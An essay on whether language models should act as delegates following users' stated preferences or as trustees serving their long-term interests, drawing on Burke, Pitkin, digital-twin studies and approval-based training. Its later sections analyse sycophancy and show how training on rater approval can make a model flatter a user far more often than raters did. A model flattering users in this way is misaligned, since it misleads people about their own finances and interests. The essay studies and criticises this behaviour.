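# Delegates and Trustees: Should Language Models Follow Users' Stated Preferences or Their Long-Term Interests?

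## The two roles in politics and what they mean for a language model

In political theory, a delegate is a representative who does what constituents say they want or would choose, and a trustee is one who relies on independent judgement about what is good for them. Theorists have argued over the two roles since the eighteenth century, mostly with legislators in mind. The same choice arises with language models when people ask them for advice, when researchers use them to predict how people would answer a survey, and when someone proposes that the models vote on people's behalf.

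A 58-year-old woman might ask a language model how to vote on a measure that would raise the state pension and pay for it with a higher tax on wages. She rents her home, has almost no savings and has always voted for the same party, which opposes the measure. She gives the model the text of the measure, describes her circumstances and mentions that she generally votes with her party. A model acting as a delegate would recommend voting no, because that follows her stated loyalty to the party. A model acting as a trustee would calculate that she would pay the tax for about nine years and draw the larger pension for perhaps twenty, and would recommend voting yes. Both answers could be free of factual errors. The trustee's calculation may leave out things she cares about, such as the cost to younger workers, and the policy itself is disputed. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues,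 2025), which compared the two roles on simulated policy votes, lists the expansion of government pensions among the questions on which experts have no clear agreement.

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. It writes by picking a likely piece, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The likelihoods depend on adjustable values, often billions of them, which the developer first sets by having the program predict the next piece throughout an enormous body of text and correcting the values when it predicts badly. The program can then continue any text, but it makes a poor assistant because it may, for example, respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on human feedback. Commonly, people compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. The developer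 trains a second model to predict those marks, then adjusts the language model to make replies with high predicted marks more likely. An approval signal is a rating or comparison that someone makes at or near the time of reading and that a developer uses in this way.

A stated preference is what a person says she wants, in an instruction, a survey answer or a vote. The woman's remark about her party is one. If she had written two messages earlier that she dreads being poor at seventy, a delegate would have to decide which of the two preferences to act on, so even this role calls for some judgement. Long-term interests are what is good for a person over years, whether or not she now asks for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, some theorists understand a constituent's best interests in terms of the preferences she expresses, and others appeal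 to objective standards. Those who rely on expressed preferences will see less distance between the two roles.

Behavioural cloning trains a model to reproduce the choices a person has made or would make, which produces a delegate that needs no instructions. A clone trained on the woman's thirty years of party-line votes would vote no on the pension, even in the one year when she would have crossed party lines. Fulay and colleagues map the political roles onto machine learning in a similar way. They treat a cloned model as a delegate, and a model optimised for a learned reward as a trustee, where the reward is meant to capture the person's true welfare. The mapping is useful, but ordinary chatbots fit it awkwardly. Training on human feedback optimises them for a learned reward, as a trustee would be, but that reward records what raters approved of, which is closer to a delegate's target.

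### Burke and the binding mandate

The best-known defence of the trustee is *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, which the writer and politician Edmund Burke gave in November 1774, when Bristol elected him and another man to the House of Commons. The other man had just told the voters that his will ought to be subservient to theirs, and Burke disagreed. He agreed that a member should give great weight to his voters' wishes, stay in constant communication with them, and always put their interest before his own. But he argued that a member must not give up his judgement, because he owes it to his voters, and "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

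Burke offers two independent arguments against binding representatives to their voters' instructions. The first concerns information. Lawmaking is a matter of reason, he says, and an instruction fixes the conclusion before the discussion, so the people who decide may be three hundred miles from the people who hear the arguments. This argument would lose its force if the voters could attend the debate, but the second would still hold. Burke sees Parliament as the assembly of one nation with one interest, so if Bristol wants something plainly opposed to the good of the rest of the country, its member should stay as far from pursuing it as any other member.

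Burke rejected the binding, or imperative, mandate, an arrangement with medieval roots in which representatives must vote as their voters order and voters may dismiss those who do not. The French Constitution of 1791 prohibited it on the ground that each deputy represents the whole nation. The Paris Commune revived it. Most representative democracies now let representatives vote as they choose, and many forbid binding orders.

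The mandate has a better case than this record suggests. Burke himself concedes that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will ought to prevail. Much of what appears on a ballot is at least partly a matter of will. A debate in London does not settle how much income a woman in Bristol should give up now for security later. The rest of the case is distrust of representatives. James Madison, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the thinker most closely associated with the delegate position, warned that enlightened statesmen would not always be at the helm. (His own remedy was a large and varied republic, so he can't be cited in support of a strict mandate.) The dispute therefore depends on how far a question calls for judgement and on how good and honest the representative's judgement is, and both points also apply to a language model.

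According to the editorial matter in a modern edition of Burke's speech, he acted against the wishes of his Bristol constituents on several issues, and by 1780 they were so discontented that he could not win and withdrew from the poll.

### What legislators and voters prefer

In *The Role of the Representative*, Eulau, Wahlke and colleagues (1959) concluded that the roles of delegate and trustee form a continuum, whereas Burke wrote as if a member had to be one or the other. They interviewed between 91 and 100 per cent of the members of the state legislatures of California, New Jersey, Ohio and Tennessee, for about two hours each, and sorted them by how they described their job and their grounds for making decisions. Some members were delegates, some were trustees, and others, whom the researchers called politicos, expressed both orientations and fell towards the middle of the continuum.

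Later work mostly agrees. Cooper and Richardson (2006), in *Institutions and Representational Roles in American State Legislatures*, used a 2003 survey of 447 legislators in eight states and found that more leaned towards trustee than towards delegate. They also report from earlier studies that most legislators fall somewhere in the middle and that many take different roles on different issues. The public may lean the other way. Eulau and colleagues cite four American opinion polls from before and around the Second World War that asked whether a member of Congress should vote as the district feels or by personal judgement. Between 61 and 66 per cent chose the district in three of the polls, but only 37 per cent did in the fourth. Differences in wording may explain part of that gap, and the polls are too old to compare directly with the 2003 survey. Still, they are weak evidence that representatives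 find the trustee's role more attractive than the people they represent do, so it would be unwise to leave the choice of role entirely to the representative or, in the case of a language model, to the company that builds it.

Political scientists disagree about how much these labels explain. Andeweg and Thomassen object that members of parliament will readily place themselves on the scale when a researcher asks, but that their answers give little insight into how representatives and the people they represent actually deal with each other. Cooper and Richardson offer a partial reply. In their survey, self-described delegates were much more likely to hold frequent office hours in the district. This links the label to contact with constituents, but not to votes. The same caution applies even more strongly to language models. An instruction to "act in the user's best interest" is also a label,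 and we can tell which role the model fills only from its answers to particular questions.

### Pitkin on wishes, interests and explanation

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), sides with neither role. To represent people, she argues, is to make them present when they are absent, so the representative must really act, and the represented must in some sense act through the representative. A messenger who carries a sealed vote fails the first condition, and a guardian who decides for an infant fails the second, since the infant has no judgement of its own. In the passages that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Pitkin concludes that the representative must act in the represented person's interest, and in a manner responsive to that person's wishes. The person need not have issued any order, but her wishes must be "potentially there and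 potentially relevant", and she must not object to what the representative does in her name.

If both conditions hold, the representative's actions should normally match the person's wishes, and a serious, lasting conflict between them is a sign that representation has broken down. Pitkin holds that a representative who acts against a person's wishes needs a good reason based on that person's own interest, and owes her an explanation of why her wishes and her interest conflict. On this account, a model may tell the 58-year-old to vote yes if it also tells her that this departs from her party's line and explains the nine years of tax and the twenty years of pension. It may not recommend yes as though that were what she had asked for.

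Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, distinguishes one-way explanations, such as the published opinions of the US Supreme Court, from two-way ones, in which both parties ask questions and find out whether they still agree. A chatbot is well suited to two-way explanations. The woman can reply that she worries about her daughter's wages, and the chatbot can revise the calculation.

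However, Pitkin's account treats the absence of objection as a mark of good representation, and that absence is informative only if the representative has not manufactured the agreement. Constructivist theorists hold that representation itself shapes the preferences of the represented. Even a moderate version of that view is a reason to doubt Pitkin's test, because a sufficiently persuasive adviser would always pass it.

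### Rehfeld's three questions

Burke's two arguments already suggest that "trustee" covers more than one idea. *Representation Rethought* (Rehfeld, 2009) finds three distinctions within the contrast between delegates and trustees: whether the representative aims at the good of all or the good of a part, whether they rely on their own judgement or someone else's, and how responsive they are to sanction, which for a legislator usually means the prospect of losing the next election. With two possible answers to each, there are eight ideal types rather than two. Burke aimed at the good of the nation, used his own judgement and did little to avoid punishment at the polls, but those answers need not go together. A member could care only about Bristol, rely on his own judgement of what would help it, and still worry about losing the next election.

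The model that recommends yes on the pension is an unusual Burkean because it pursues the good of one voter. Burke would have asked how the measure would affect the country, and he might have recommended no to a woman who stood to gain from it. When people call an AI system a trustee, they usually mean that it uses independent judgement to serve a single user. That idea is coherent, but it is not the one Burke defended at Bristol. Developers could also build a model that follows Burke, which would sometimes advise users against their own interests for the sake of everyone else. Most people who ask for advice would probably want to know beforehand which kind of model they were using.

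A model can draw on more sources of judgement than the old debate allowed. It can defer to the user, follow a third party such as her political party or a panel of economists, or produce a verdict of its own. The last option needs care, because a model's "own" judgement is a product of the text it learned from, the raters who marked its replies and the developer who chose both. Where experts agree, a trustee's answer can rest on their findings, which the user can check. Experts do not agree on the pension, so a trustee's answer there has to rest on whatever leanings the training left behind.

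Users can sanction a language model by rating a reply poorly, arguing with it or cancelling their subscriptions. A legislator who fears the voters can still decide whether to give in to them, but a model has no such choice about approval signals, because the developer uses them to change the values that produce all its later replies. A model trained heavily on approval is therefore highly responsive to sanction whatever role its instructions assign, and telling it to act as a trustee does not undo that training.

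This bears on sycophancy, the agreement or praise that a model gives because the user wants it rather than because it is warranted. Fulay and colleagues use the contrast between delegate and trustee to describe sycophancy as serving short-term preferences at the expense of the user's long-term interest in accurate information. This view has some merit, but on Rehfeld's division sycophancy looks more like too much responsiveness to sanction than like deference to the user's judgement. A model that replies "your party opposes this measure, so on your own rule you would vote no" is a good delegate and has not flattered the user. Burke also distinguished serving voters from flattering them. He ended his speech by calling himself their devoted servant, and added that they did not wish for a flatterer.

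### Where the comparison fails

A chatbot in conversation serves one person, while a member of parliament represents many, and this weakens the case for a trustee. Burke's voters were three hundred miles from the debate, but the woman with the ballot can hear every argument before she decides and can answer back. Cooper and Richardson expected more trustees among legislators from mixed districts because it is hard to work out what a divided district wants. A model that is unsure what she prefers can ask her. Burke's argument from information regains its strength only where a model decides without consulting the person, as when it casts votes for thousands of people on questions they have never read.

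Nobody elects a language model or can vote it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several substitutes for elections, including legal penalties, damage to reputation and market accountability, which is pressure from consumers' and investors' decisions about what to buy and fund. These constrain the companies that build models only loosely, and individual users have little influence over those companies. Evidence from legislatures suggests that weaker accountability affects how representatives see their role. Cooper and Richardson found that term limits, which weaken the fear of losing the next election, make legislators more likely to think of themselves as trustees. Models also lack authorisation to represent people. Wendy Salkin, a philosopher whose work the same encyclopedia entry covers, uses the term "informal representative" for a party that an audience treats as speaking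 for a group, although no election or other systematic procedure selected it. A model would fit this description if a city council treated the model's predictions as a neighbourhood's opinion, and the residents might never learn that it was representing them.

A language model's mistakes are harder to offset than a legislator's. A member who misjudges the pension casts one vote among hundreds, and members with other prejudices vote the other way. Madison's hope for a large republic rested on this kind of variety. One model can advise millions of voters in the same month, and it will tend to give similar answers to people in similar circumstances, so a slight bias in each conversation pushes the whole electorate in one direction. Better judgement spreads in the same way, and a model acting as a trustee that was reliably right about pensions would do good on a scale no legislator could match.

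A model that does not defer to its user still depends on its developer, much as Burke, though independent of Bristol, depended on a patron. The same edition of Burke's speech records that after 1780 he accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, and kept it until he retired in 1794. A model's developer chooses the training data, writes the instructions that come before the user's question and has to earn money, and its interests only partly coincide with the user's. A firm that relies on returning customers has a reason to prefer agreeable replies. One that fears a political scandal has a reason to make its model give no recommendation on any ballot measure, and the model would then act as neither a delegate nor a trustee for the woman.

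## How models are built to reproduce a person's stated preferences

A delegate has to find out what the person it represents wants. A chatbot can ask her, but a model that predicts her survey answers, or her vote on a measure she has never read, has to work from recorded information about her. When researchers set up a model to answer as one particular person would, they call it a digital twin. The twin of the 58-year-old woman in the pension example succeeds if it votes as she would.

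### What the model receives

The easiest record to collect is a short list of demographic facts, such as age, sex, education, region and party. The same list fits thousands of people, so the model can at best give their most common answer.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared demographic lists with richer material from 1,052 American adults. Each participant wrote a short paragraph about themselves, filled in long questionnaires and spent about two hours talking to an AI voice interviewer, which asked for their life story and their views on current issues and generated follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged nearly 6,500 words. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset for building digital twins, relies on questionnaires alone. More than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions on topics including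 their personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences.

The developer can give the model less than the whole record for each question. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built twins from a long-running panel of Dutch households. In their fullest version, the model received a summary of a person's past answers and the earlier answers most similar to the current question. For the pension measure, those similar answers might include what the woman once said about taxes on wages.

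### Prompting, fine-tuning and the training objective

A developer can prompt a model by putting the person's record before the question and adding an instruction to answer as that person would. This doesn't change the model's adjustable values. Park and colleagues built their main simulations this way, and Fulay and colleagues also used prompts for the delegates in their policy-vote experiment.

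Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters by continuing its training on recorded choices. Developers often use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation, which instead freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Few people have left enough recorded choices to train a model on theirs alone, so the developer usually trains one model on many people's choices and pairs each choice with a description of the person who made it.

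The standard objective for this kind of cloning is to maximise the log-probability of the recorded choices. Write x for a person's record together with a question, y for the answer that person gave, and p(y | x) for the probability that the model assigns to that answer. Training adjusts the model's values to make this sum as large as possible:

log p(y₁ | x₁) + log p(y₂ | x₂) + … + log p(yₙ | xₙ)

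A choice to which the model gave a probability of 0.8 adds −0.22 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds −2.30, so the sum falls most when the model confidently predicted a different choice. A cloned model is a delegate because the sum does not depend on whether a choice was good for the person who made it. A vote that the woman cast by mistake counts as much as one she thought about for a week.

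Suppose the data contain 100 women with the same description, of whom 60 voted no on the pension and 40 voted yes. If p is the probability that the model assigns to no, their part of the training objective is 60 log p + 40 log (1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.6. A well-trained model therefore outputs the 60/40 split, and the developer still has to turn it into a vote for each woman. Always taking the likelier answer is right for 60 of them but makes all 100 vote no. Drawing each vote at random, with a 0.6 chance of no, roughly preserves the split but is right for only about 52 (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). Unless the record distinguishes the women, the developer has to give up either some accuracy about individuals or some of the variety in the group.

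### Scoring a twin on answers it has not seen

To test a twin, researchers hide some of a person's answers, ask the model to predict them and count the matches. The hidden answers must not appear elsewhere in the model's input. Park and colleagues removed the questions they were about to ask from the twins' input. They also checked 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions for near-duplicates, and dropped 27 survey questions as a result. Even so, they estimate that people directly answered about one in ten of the remaining questions in their interviews, and that the interviews give some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. A delegate may use answers it has already been given, but a score that includes them is weaker evidence of how well it predicts answers to questions the person has never discussed.

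Raw accuracy also understates how well a twin performs, because people do not repeat their own answers reliably. Suppose the woman answers 100 questions and, when asked again two weeks later, gives the same answer to 80. If her twin matches 72 of her original answers, its raw accuracy is 72 per cent. Dividing by her own consistency gives 72/80, or 0.90. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a score of 1.0 means the twin matches a person's answers as well as that person does two weeks later. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports a raw accuracy of 71.7 per cent for the twins of the 500-question dataset, which is about 87.7 per cent of the human benchmark and implies that people repeated about 82 per cent of their own answers.

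A method can score well on this ratio without distinguishing between people. In Park and colleagues' data, predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone matches 59.3 per cent of responses. Since participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their own answers, this method scores 0.75. The ratio can also exceed 1.0. If the woman wavers on a yes-or-no question and says no with a probability of 0.7 each time, two of her answers will agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a twin that always says no will agree with her 70 per cent of the time and score 1.2. On such questions, it isn't clear which of her answers a delegate should follow.

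### Choosing between policies in Brazil

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, fine-tuned language models on people's policy choices. The data came from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Visitors saw two proposals at a time and picked the one they preferred. The site's organisers had taken the 67 proposals from the candidates' programmes. A visitor might, for example, choose between investing in clean energy and strengthening a scheme of subsidised pharmacies. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, whose first chapter is based on the same study, counts 8,719 choices by 267 people.

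The researchers fine-tuned six models, all now old, on half of the participants and tested them on the other half. Each example used a template sentence to describe a participant, such as a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree who lives in Rio de Janeiro, and gave the proposal that participant chose. LLaMA-2 7B did best, predicting 76.7 per cent of choices correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 70.4 per cent, and Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B just over 69. The other two models were LLaMA-3 8B and Gemma 7B. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, did no better than chance.

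As a baseline, the study used a "bundle rule", which assumes that liberal voters always pick proposals from Lula's programme and conservatives always pick proposals from Bolsonaro's. Gudiño-Rosero sorts the choices by the voter's ideology and by which programme contained the chosen proposal, which gives four comparisons for each model. The models beat the rule in 21 of the 24 comparisons. When liberals chose a Lula proposal, every model was right at least 80 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for the rule. The three exceptions all involved liberals who chose a Bolsonaro proposal, where a party label is most misleading. The rule cannot predict a choice between two proposals from the same candidate, but the models still predicted these correctly between 65 and 77 per cent of the time.

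These results are weaker evidence about individuals than they seem. The models had seen no choices by the people in the test half and worked from demographics alone, so all liberal graduates in Rio of the same age and sex had the same twin. A model that had learnt only which proposals are popular could also beat the bundle rule, which ignores popularity, and it would do well on two proposals from the same candidate. The study's consistency figure of 95.4 per cent describes the preferences of the whole sample, so it cannot be used to normalise the accuracy for a single person.

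The case is stronger for groups. The researchers gave each proposal a win rate, the share of pairings it won. The win rates among a random 5 per cent of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in the full sample's win rates. When they added a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining people, the figure rose to about 75 per cent. When they started with a quarter of the participants, adding predictions raised the figure by 7 to 10 percentage points.

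### How close the newer twins come

The current version of Park and colleagues' paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic. Its main test is 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes to politics, religion, family and institutions. The last column below divides each accuracy by 79.5 per cent, the share of answers that participants repeated.

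| What Park and colleagues gave the model | Accuracy (%) | Divided by retest consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No model: the sample's most common answer | 59.3 | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 60.4 | 0.76 |
| The person's own short paragraph | 59.7 | 0.75 |
| Survey answers | 69.3 | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 0.92 |
| Interview and survey answers, with a fine-tuned open model | 75.2 | 0.95 |

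*Synthetic Personalities* reports scores of 0.83 for the interview and 0.86 for the combination in an earlier version of the study. Predictions from demographics are almost no better than always guessing the most common answer. Using the full record closes about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency.

The information mattered more than the training. The open model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached only 62.2 per cent when fine-tuned on demographics alone, but 69.0 per cent with the full record and no fine-tuning. Removing a random four fifths of the interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Boosted decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, reached 72.6 per cent using demographics and survey answers, about the same as the best prompted twin. However, the trees had to learn from other people's answers to the question they were predicting,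 whereas a prompted twin can attempt a question that nobody has answered yet, as a delegate must with a new ballot measure.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, finding that a person's 500 answers added almost no accuracy beyond demographics. They invited people from the 500-question dataset back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes. Each twin was scored by how close its answer was to the person's, so on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 for a person who answered 5 gets 0.833. Twins with the full record averaged 0.748, twins with 14 demographic facts 0.746, a model with no information about the person 0.734, and random numbers 0.629.

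The full record did help rank participants relative to one another. Across participants, the correlation between the twins' answers and the human ones averaged 0.197, against 0.145 with demographics only. Peng and colleagues give an example of how this can happen without a gain in accuracy. Two people of similar background rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic twins answer 3 for both, and full twins answer 3 and 5. All four answers are one point off, but only the full twins' answers are in the right order. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to know who feels more control, but it is little use to a delegate, who has to get each person's vote right.

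Park and colleagues repeated one of these tests. Their demographic twins agreed with a model that had no information about anyone 75 per cent of the time, but with the people they stood for only 61 per cent of the time. Twins built from interviews and surveys agreed with that model 64 per cent of the time and with their own people 73 per cent of the time. The two papers most likely disagree because Park's team used the General Social Survey, which covers much the same subjects as the interviews and the other survey questions, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately chose new subjects. Better models probably explain less of the difference, since Peng's team also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, and the twins' performance remained modest at best. Three members of Park's team, whose results were more favourable, founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, though they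 collected the data before it existed. On either account, the woman's twin should do better on pensions if she has talked about retirement than if she has answered 500 questions about other things.

Richer records did not help twins predict choices that involve money. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games for real stakes, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the full record, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. A twin can apparently learn a person's stated views on fairness without learning how she divides money. A vote falls between an attitude and a choice with consequences, so good scores on survey questions may overstate how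 well a twin would reproduce a person's vote.

The Dutch twins provide a check from outside the United States. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 per cent of answers with no information about the respondent, 50.7 per cent with background facts, and 53.1 per cent with a summary and the most relevant past answers. These are raw figures, but the gain from knowing about the person is small, at most 5.3 percentage points.

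### Whom the twins misrepresent

Uneven accuracy across groups is an old concern. Park and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, among the studies that drew attention to differences by ideology, race and gender. Gudiño-Rosero reports that all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than people without a degree, even after he balanced the data. Peng and colleagues found their twins more accurate for richer and better-educated people and for political moderates.

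Some of this unevenness may come from the people themselves. With the full record, Park and colleagues measured a gap of 5.2 percentage points between the ideological groups that the twins predicted best and worst, down from 7.9 with demographics alone. The groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently their members repeated their answers over two weeks. Comparisons of how well twins serve different groups should therefore account for this consistency. With the full record, the gaps by education and income also shrank, though the gap by religious attendance grew slightly.

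The twins are also too much alike. Their answers varied less than the human ones in 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes. In the newest example, Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to create twins of members of Pew's American panel. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' overall results differed from the panel members' by an average of 12 percentage points. *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), also from Pew, reports that when asked whether the United States or China benefits more from trade between them, 98 per cent of the twins chose China, compared with 42 per cent of the people. Many people instead said that both countries benefit equally or that they weren't sure.

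The twins' answers vary less than people's partly because, as in the example of the 100 women, a twin that always gives the likeliest answer never gives the minority's. Training on human feedback also reduces the variation. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) explain in *SimBench* that learning to predict text rewards a model for covering every answer that people give, while optimising a learned reward pushes it towards the one reply that scores best. Richer records restore some of the variation. In Park and colleagues' data, the spread of the twins' answers was 70 per cent of the human spread with demographics and 87 per cent with interviews and surveys.

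Twins exaggerate party differences. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that Pew's twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of Republicans and 5 per cent of Democrats approved of President Trump in April 2026. The twins' figures were 88 and 8, which widened the gap from 64 points to 80. Outdated knowledge may explain some of this, because 84 per cent of Republicans had approved in early 2025 and the twins' answers did not reflect the later decline. It can hardly explain all of it. Park and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between people's attitudes and their ideology, compared with 0.57 for demographic twins and 0.38 for twins with the full record.

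This is the most serious of the errors for the woman with the pension measure, because a twin that overstates party loyalty is likely to get wrong the one vote on which she breaks with her party. The twin would then fail even by a delegate's standard, though an observer who knew only her party would think it had represented her faithfully.

The evidence on wording is less consistent. The layout of a question and its answer options can matter a good deal. Gudiño and colleagues had to show their models each pair of proposals in both orders, because the order of the options biases the answer. Pew's twins tended to avoid the ends of answer scales: none of them rated phrases such as "honest" or "mentally sharp" as describing Trump very well, though between one in ten and one in four Americans do. The way a developer phrases the record seems to matter little. Park and colleagues tried several versions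 of their instructions on 64 participants and found no difference in accuracy, and replacing the interviews with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy by less than one point. People are also sensitive to the framing of a survey question, so a perfect copy would share some of that sensitivity.

### Whether divided opinion makes cloning harder

If models built to imitate individuals fail mainly on questions where people disagree, they are least reliable as delegates on the questions for which people most want one. The most direct evidence comes from Jia and colleagues, who analysed about 130,000 predictions to see which features of a question or a person were associated with accurate predictions. The strongest predictor was how much people's answers to a question varied, with the models more accurate when answers varied less. The models were least accurate for people who gave unusual answers.

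Some of that pattern is mechanical. A twin that always gives the majority answer is right 95 per cent of the time when 95 per cent of people agree, and half the time when they split evenly, although it predicts individual differences equally badly in both cases. A fair test would take the twin's accuracy on each question and either subtract the accuracy of always giving the most common answer or divide by how often people repeat their own answers.

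*SimBench*, by Hu and colleagues, combines 20 datasets and asks models to predict how a group's answers divide. A score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally common. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 in 2025. The researchers also compared 13 models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Where people largely agreed, this training raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and vanished at a level equivalent to a split of about three to one on a yes-or-no question. On the most divided questions, the training made predictions worse. The comparison covers groups and older models, and it does not measure how large the remaining errors are.

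A question that divides the country can still be easy to predict if people divide by party and the twin's record includes the person's party. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists questions on which twins came within 5 points of the real survey for at least one of two models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, including whether to suspend all asylum applications and whether abortion should be easier or harder to obtain. Politics and values were also among the subjects on which the Dutch twins came closest to the real distribution of answers. But Peng and colleagues found weaker correlations between twins and people on political outcomes than on other outcomes.

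The evidence is limited and mixed. It is reasonable to expect more wrong votes on divided questions, because a guess is more likely to be right when nearly everyone agrees, but nobody has shown that twins capture less about individuals on those questions. The studies also sort questions by subject or by how much the public disagrees, whereas Fulay and colleagues sort theirs by whether experts agree. The public can be evenly split on a question that experts consider settled.

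## Why training on users' approval can neglect their long-term interests

A cloned model learns from the choices people made, whether or not those choices were good for them. Ordinary chatbots learn largely from which replies people liked when they read them. This approval is a sensible measure for many requests, since a reader can tell at once whether an explanation is clear. It is a poorer measure for questions about money, illness or marriage, because the reply people like most may leave them worse off in five years, and they give their approval before those effects appear.

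### From a comparison to a reward

Suppose the 58-year-old woman in the pension example tells a chatbot that she plans to stop working at sixty because she has earned a rest. The model writes two replies. The first congratulates her on knowing her own mind. The second warns that, with rent to pay and almost no savings, she will probably run short of money in the seven years before her state pension starts, and suggests part-time work. A paid worker who will never meet her usually rates the replies, although developers also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users.

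The developer fits a reward model to the raters' marks, and it gives each reply a single number, r. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If 73 of 100 raters prefer the flattering reply, the fitted probability is 0.73, just as a clone reproduces a 60/40 split in its data. The formula then gives a reward gap of r(A) − r(B) = log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The developer learns only this gap from the hundred comparisons. It is still about 1 if the woman believes the congratulations and cannot pay her rent at 63, or if the 27 raters who disagreed were the only ones who knew anything about pensions.

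When the developer trains the language model on these rewards, it usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In the idealised solution, this training multiplies the odds of the flattering reply over the candid one by exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model initially wrote each reply equally often, a gap of 1 and β = 0.2 would raise the odds to about 148 to 1. The model would then flatter her more than 99 per cent of the time, although only 73 per cent of the raters preferred flattery. Hu and colleagues described the same narrowing for survey answers. Real training never quite reaches this solution, so the example shows the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to its size.

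Nothing in the formula favours flattery. If 73 raters had preferred the warning, the same arithmetic would have produced a candid model, and developers can tell raters to reward honesty. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now often add synthetic training data generated from a written specification of how the model should behave, though human feedback remains central. Training on approval therefore neglects a user's interests only where raters like something bad for her and no other part of the training corrects for it.

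### Why the data lack later outcomes

The outcomes that matter to the woman arrive years after the conversation, when the developer has long since replaced the model. They are also rare, since she will retire once but may rate hundreds of replies before then. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a credit-assignment problem: over longer horizons feedback becomes sparser and noisier, and training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. Even if a developer learned that she was short of money at 63, it would have to work out whether a chatbot was to blame, because by then she will also have talked to her daughter, read the newspapers and perhaps lost her job. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, make the same point about attribution. They add that diary studies and panels, which can follow people over time, are hard to run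 on a large scale and usually produce results too late to influence a model's training.

Measuring a model's effect on users' well-being takes far more people and time than collecting ratings of its replies. By a rough calculation, a researcher comparing two versions of a model needs about 6,300 people in each group to have the conventional 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect on well-being of 0.05 standard deviations. The researcher also has to follow them all for weeks, whereas a rater can compare two replies in about a minute. Developers could wait to collect ratings until the advice has had time to take effect, but they would get far fewer of them.

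Pre-release tests often have the same gap. According to Anderson and colleagues, tests confined to a single session can accurately measure a reply's immediate quality but miss harms that build up over many conversations, such as regret or growing reliance.

Commercial measures push in the same direction. Anderson and colleagues point to usage-based pricing and retention targets, which reward continued use even when the user would be better off using the product less. Denton and colleagues describe a similar history with recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people in a feed. Companies first aimed for clicks and likes. When these often turned out to differ from what users wanted in the longer run, platforms began to aim for "long-term value", but most measured it by whether people kept coming back, so the longer horizon did little to shift the target from the company's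 income to users' interests.

### Impulsive choices and considered wishes

In a 2022 paper, *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, the economists and computer scientists Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argue that a platform can neglect its users' long-term interests even when it isn't greedy. They model a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour. Each user has inconsistent preferences. An impulsive part of the user keeps going as long as the next item is tempting, and a considered part weighs the time against other things the user could be doing.

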